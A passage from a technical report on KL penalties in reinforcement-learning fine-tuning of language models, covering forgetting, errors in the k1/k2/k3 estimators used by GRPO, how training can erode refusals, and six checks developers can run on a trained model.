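Another of their baselines shows that a model trained toward a nearby policy can still end up far from where it started. This baseline fine-tuned each model on the correct responses among five samples from the original model, which is the filtering step in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, it would produce the nearest always-correct policy. But after training on MMLU, Llama 1B ended at a forward KL of 39, compared with 4 for GRPO, and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, so training doesn't have to be fully on-policy.

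The link between KL and forgetting is less well supported. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across all their models, methods and datasets. Llama 1B forgot nothing after GRPO training on Countdown, with a forward KL of 71, but lost 26 points after supervised fine-tuning on IFEval, with a KL of 61. KLs from different tasks may not be comparable, so this comparison is mainly evidence against using one KL threshold for every task.

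Two later papers question the link within a task as well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger KL came with more forgetting on one dataset of new knowledge but often with less on another, though each correlation had only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL.

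Theory gives a reason to expect exceptions. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, the later rise in its cross-entropy loss on that task equals the forward KL on the task's data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the drop in reward on an old task using the KL on the old prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard inequality behind that bound limits the drop to √(Hk/2), where H is the response length in tokens and k is the average KL per token. With 200 tokens and a KL of 0.001 per token, the reward could still fall by up to 0.32. Both results use KL on the old prompts, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new ones. Models with equal KL on the training prompts can behave very differently elsewhere, as the two-weight example in the last section showed.

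KL on the new task is also a poor measure of which correct answers the policy keeps. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the forward KL into a part that is unavoidable given the new success rate and a part that comes from changing proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones. In the example with two correct answers, ordinary gradient ascent reaches 99% accuracy with a forward KL of 3.26, and one correct answer ends up about 38 times as likely as the other. The unavoidable part is 3.19, so nearly losing a correct answer adds only 0.07.

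Supervised fine-tuning may also forget more because it teaches irrelevant details. In a simple classification model, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that training on correct examples can damage old predictions if the model also learns the examples' style. Reinforcement learning avoids this when the model starts with no preference between styles and training uses exact gradients, because the reward doesn't depend on style.

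### Training without the penalty

Some recipes for tool-using agents drop the KL penalty, as the first section mentioned. The experiments above give this choice some support, because training without a penalty usually preserved abilities on unrelated tasks. But in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour moved further from anything the policy already did.

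A model can also lose abilities on the task it is being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models on a fixed set of prompts using GRPO with no penalty. GRPO scores responses to a prompt against one another, so a forgotten problem provides no training signal once every sample fails.

Shen and colleagues define unrecovered loss as the gap between a model's best earlier accuracy on each problem and its current accuracy, averaged over problems. Their remedy, replay, stores the model's successful responses and keeps training on some of them. This minimises a forward KL to past successes, much like training on the stored answers in the section on KL direction.

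| Task and model | Accuracy: no replay | Accuracy: replay | 64 attempts: no replay | 64 attempts: replay | Unrecovered loss: no replay | Unrecovered loss: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Letter–digit puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

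The unrecovered loss on the puzzles was low without replay mainly because that model stopped learning early.

To separate the effect of the data's order from that of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, they also saved the successful responses from the GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of task and model. On coding, Llama's loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. On-policy data therefore causes some loss independently of the algorithm, because the model sees a changing selection of problems and answers.

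Restoring the KL penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced learning, and it didn't reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates. The penalty worked best on coding, where the original model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. Shen and colleagues point out that a penalty towards the original model can't protect skills that the model gained later.

### When the reward works against safety

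None of the experiments by Shenfeld, Chen or Shen and their colleagues rewarded unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but reported them only as part of an average over five tests, so gains on other tests could hide a drop in refusals.

The theory of why old behaviour survives assumes that the training target includes it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* models the target as a mixture of old and new behaviour. When the two are far apart, training with reverse KL barely changes an old part that is already correct. If the reward penalises the old behaviour, the target is different.

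Suppose a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and the new reward is 1 for completing a request and 0 for refusing. No optimal policy refuses, so the one nearest the starting model doesn't either. The table shows how often the best policy refuses under a reverse-KL penalty. Natural-gradient flow without a penalty gives the same figures at the times shown.

| Penalty strength β | Equivalent training time without a penalty | Refusals |
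|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.000004% |

Dropping a penalty of 0.05 would lose almost nothing here, because it wasn't protecting the refusals. A strong penalty would protect them but would also slow the learning of useful skills. A developer who trains without a penalty should include dangerous requests in training and reward the model for refusing them, or put a limit on harmful responses. Replay can't substitute for a correct reward, since it would store the harmful answers as successes.

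## Checking which distance was enforced and which policy resulted

Training code that includes a KL penalty may enforce a distance other than the one its developer intended, or none at all. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the code estimates the penalty from the responses it samples. Even if that estimate is correct on average, training on it can push the policy in the wrong direction.

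### Three estimators and two places to put them

As before, q(a) is the trained policy's probability of response a and p(a) is the reference model's. For a response sampled from the trained policy, the three common estimators of reverse KL are

$$k_1=\log\frac{q}{p},\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{q}{p}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{p}{q}-1-\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The average of k1 is exactly the reverse KL, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds p/q − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under full support, keeps every value of k3 at or above zero, and usually reduces the noise. The average of k2 is close to the reverse KL only when the two policies are similar.

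Code can use an estimator **in the reward**, subtracting β times its value from each response's reward and treating that value as a constant. Or it can use the estimator **as a loss**, differentiating it with respect to the network's parameters. PPO usually uses k1 in the reward, while GRPO uses k3 as a loss.

The choice matters because the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons when the policy changes:

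$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_q[k]=\mathbb{E}_q[k\,\nabla\log q]+\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla k].$$

The first term comes from the change in how often the policy gives each response, and the second from the change in the estimator's value for a given response. An estimator in the reward supplies only the first term, and an estimator used as a loss supplies only the second.

For k1, the second term is the average of ∇log q, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. So using k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient, while using it as a loss gives only noise. Differentiating k2 gives log(q/p)∇log q, the same as k1 in the reward. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − p/q)∇log q, whose average is the gradient of forward KL.

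### A policy with two responses

A policy with only two responses shows how much these gradients can differ. The table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to one response's logit. In the first case, training has raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 20%. In the second, it has cut the probability of a refusal from 20% to 0.1%. The penalty lowers the response's probability when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

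| Penalty | Harmful answer, 0.1% → 20% | Refusal, 20% → 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.883 | −0.0055 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.883 | −0.0055 |
| k2 as a loss | 0.883 | −0.0055 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.199 | −0.199 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.684 | +0.193 |

In the first case, the true reverse KL is 0.88. The k3 estimator also averages 0.88, but when used as a loss it gives less than a quarter of the correct gradient. The k2 estimator averages 2.83, more than three times the true value, but its gradient is exactly correct.

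In the second case, k3 as a loss pulls the refusal back 36 times as hard as reverse KL. Almost all of that pull comes from the one response in a thousand that is a refusal, which gets a weight of −199, so most batches of a few hundred responses contain no refusal and do almost nothing to restore it. k3 in the reward is worse, because it penalises each refusal by 194β and so trains the model to stop refusing altogether.

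### What GRPO's penalty enforces

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss are equivalent when the samples come from the current policy. According to the paper, using k3 as a loss gives a first-order approximation to the correct gradient. The approximation is good when q and p are close, but for a response that has become 200 times as likely, the k3 weight is 0.995 and the correct weight is 5.3.

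In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) identify the average k3 gradient as the gradient of KL(reference || policy). They call this reverse KL, but this report calls it forward KL. In a task with 100 possible responses, their k3 runs approached the best policy for a forward-KL penalty as the number of samples grew, but not the best policy for a reverse-KL penalty.

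They call this effect incidental. The term p/q − 1 is there only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the average of k3 unchanged. But the constant also multiplies the gradient, so it changes the strength of the penalty.

This is relevant to the dispute about KL direction. If Li, Zhou and colleagues' reverse-KL baseline used the standard GRPO code, both methods they compared penalised a form of forward KL, and rehearsal would explain even more of the gains than the earlier analysis suggested.

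Language-model code usually applies the estimator to each token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that using k3 as a loss then minimises the forward KL of each next token, averaged over partial responses written by the trained model. True forward KL would average over the reference model's partial responses. So if the trained model no longer starts a certain kind of answer, the k3 loss does not measure how it would continue one.

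Even k2 gives only part of the gradient when code differentiates it token by token. Tang and Munos point out that a per-token loss leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones. An estimator in the reward can include this effect if each token's penalty includes the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow.

### Samples from an older policy

GRPO often generates a large batch of responses and takes several update steps on it, so most updates use samples from a slightly older policy, q_old. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that each k3 value computed from these samples needs the weight q/q_old, which GRPO leaves out.

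Differentiating the weighted estimator also corrects the gradient, as *EMA Policy Gradient* shows. When q equals q_old, the weight is 1 but its gradient is ∇log q, so

$$\nabla\Big(\frac{q}{q_{\text{old}}}\,k_3\Big)=k_3\,\nabla\log q+\Big(1-\frac{p}{q}\Big)\nabla\log q=\log\frac{q}{p}\,\nabla\log q.$$

DeepSeek adopted this correction for a frontier model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the original estimator gives unbounded weights to tokens whose probability has fallen far below the reference, which makes training noisy and unstable. The TRL training library offers the correction through the option `use_bias_correction_kl=True`, according to its documentation page *Paper Index*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes another fix, available in the verl library, that keeps the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. That gradient is exact only for samples from the current policy.

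*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the gradient wrong, and recommends putting the KL term in the reward until libraries correct it. The token weights don't account for the preceding text having come from the older policy. Shah and colleagues note that a full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in a response, which is very noisy for long responses.

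### How much the error matters in training

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with β = 0.5, always sampling from the current policy. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 41.4 |
| k1 as a loss | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| k2 as a loss | 24.0 | 29.6 |
| k3 as a loss | 24.1 | 31.4 |

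As the theory predicts, using k1 as a loss did about as well as using no penalty, although the 7B model drifted further from the reference late in training. k2 held the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and scored slightly lower. Both runs used the same β, so this shows only that k2 was the stronger penalty at that value.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics at four values of β, using k1 or k3 either in the reward or as a loss. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β, which the sign error in the two-response table would explain. Using k3 in both places supplies both terms of the gradient. The Qwen model trained well this way and did better on unrelated tasks than with any other arrangement they compared.

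k1 as a loss made some runs unstable. k3 as a loss was stable but scored lower than k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. These comparisons also use equal β, so some of the gap could come from a difference in effective strength.

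Measurements from the Qwen runs fit the claim that using k3 as a loss enforces forward KL. On both mathematics and biology questions, k3 as a loss kept forward KL lower and the model's answers more random than k1 in the reward did.

The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, using k3 as a loss and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. But when they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, the two models started much further apart, and k3 made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL.

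### Six checks on a trained model

Training can fall short of the best policy for its penalty even when the code is correct, so a developer also has to examine the model. Each check below can reveal a failure that the earlier ones miss.

1. Find the estimator in the code, where it is placed, and which policy supplies the samples. This reveals a penalty that enforces the wrong distance or none.
2. Measure both KLs and the largest probability ratios in each direction. This reveals lost safeguards and newly common exploits.
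3. Measure the rate of severe outcomes as well as the average cost. This reveals a policy that meets its limit mainly by reducing mild harm.
4. Repeat the measurements on prompts outside the training set. This reveals safety that doesn't carry over and damage that spreads.
5. Compare distances at matched reward or matched cost. This reveals an apparent advantage that comes only from a stronger or weaker penalty.
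6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. This reveals results that depend on luck.

The earlier example with three responses shows what each check can find. The reference model gives the severely harmful response 5% of the time. Training with each of five distances produces a different policy, and all five policies meet the cost limit of 0.25.

| Distance that selected the policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Factor by which severe harm fell | Severe responses per 1,000 |
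|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean on probabilities | 0.052 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.049 | 0.169 | 75 | 0.7 |
| Reverse KL | 0.044 | 0.092 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Forward KL | 0.050 | 0.075 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Euclidean on logits | 0.098 | 0.125 | 3.3 | 15 |

Suppose the developer sets the reward to minus the cost and chooses β = 3.7, expecting the reverse-KL policy in the third row. If the code differentiates k3, the best policy is instead the forward-KL one for that β. Its expected cost is 0.35, well over the limit, and 1.4% of its responses are severely harmful. One quick test is to set the reward to zero and start training from a policy that differs from the reference model. A correct penalty will bring the policy back to the reference model, but k1 used as a loss won't. Because k3 used as a loss will also bring it back, the developer should also compare the code's gradients with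 exact ones on a policy with two or three possible responses.

The first four policies have nearly the same reverse KL, between 0.044 and 0.052, but their forward KLs range from 0.075 to infinity, so it helps to measure both. Averaging k1 over the trained model's responses estimates reverse KL, and averaging log(p/q) over the reference model's responses estimates forward KL. The largest values of q/p among the trained model's responses point to possible exploits, and the largest values of p/q among the reference model's responses point to behaviour that training has removed. Long responses can have huge ratios simply because of their length, so it also helps to sort responses into classes, such as refusals and severe harm, and compare the rate of each class between the two models.

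k3 can mislead as a measurement too. In the case where refusals fell from 20% to 0.1%, the true reverse KL is 0.22. About three quarters of batches of 256 responses would contain no refusal, and k3 would then average only 0.023, while k1 would average 0.22. Liu and colleagues show the same problem with two bell curves whose true KL is 1.13. In four trials with 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged about 1.13 every time, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

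**Severe outcomes.** The five policies differ in their rates of severe harm but not in average cost. These rates are low, so measuring them takes many responses. A test of 300 responses from the reverse-KL policy has about a one in three chance of finding no severe harm. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between that policy and the forward-KL one, a test needs about 6,000 responses from each.

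**Other prompts.** Suppose the model reaches the reverse-KL policy on prompts like those in training, but still behaves like the reference model on 10% of the prompts that users send. Its overall expected cost is then 0.30, which is over the limit, and severe harm occurs 0.83% of the time instead of 0.37%. Testing only on training prompts would miss both problems. The kinds of prompt recommended earlier for a KL penalty during fine-tuning also suit this test. Reporting results separately for each kind would show failures that an overall average could hide.

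**Matched comparisons.** At β = 3.7, a forward-KL penalty leaves almost four times as much severe harm as a reverse-KL penalty. Lowering the forward-KL β to 1.7 reduces its cost to 0.25 and the ratio to two, so part of the original gap came from the strength of the penalty. To account for this, a developer can train models with each distance at several values of β and compare those that reach the same cost or reward.

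Matching models on one of the KLs would be unfair, because a model trained to keep reverse KL low will look efficient on a graph of reward against reverse KL. A better test matches models on reward or cost, then compares outcomes that none of the penalties measures directly, such as severe harm on new prompts.

β may not even mean the same thing in two GRPO runs. The original method divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty alone. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, the penalty acts as if β were a hundred times smaller. *What Broke & Why* adds that libraries average the loss over tokens in different ways, so the same recipe can give different results in each. A report of a KL-penalised run should therefore state the estimator, its placement and the averaging rule along with β.

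**Seeds.** In tests of 1,000 responses, the reverse-KL policy would typically give between two and six severe responses and the forward-KL policy between five and ten, so even perfectly trained models could rank in the wrong order. Training adds further variation, which larger tests of the same model don't measure. The single-run results on emergent misalignment don't measure it either. Shah and colleagues averaged their final scores over three seeds, which is better, but if a failure happens in one run out of ten, three runs would still miss it 73% of the time. For safety, the developer should report the worst seed as well as the average, and run all six checks on the model that users will receive.
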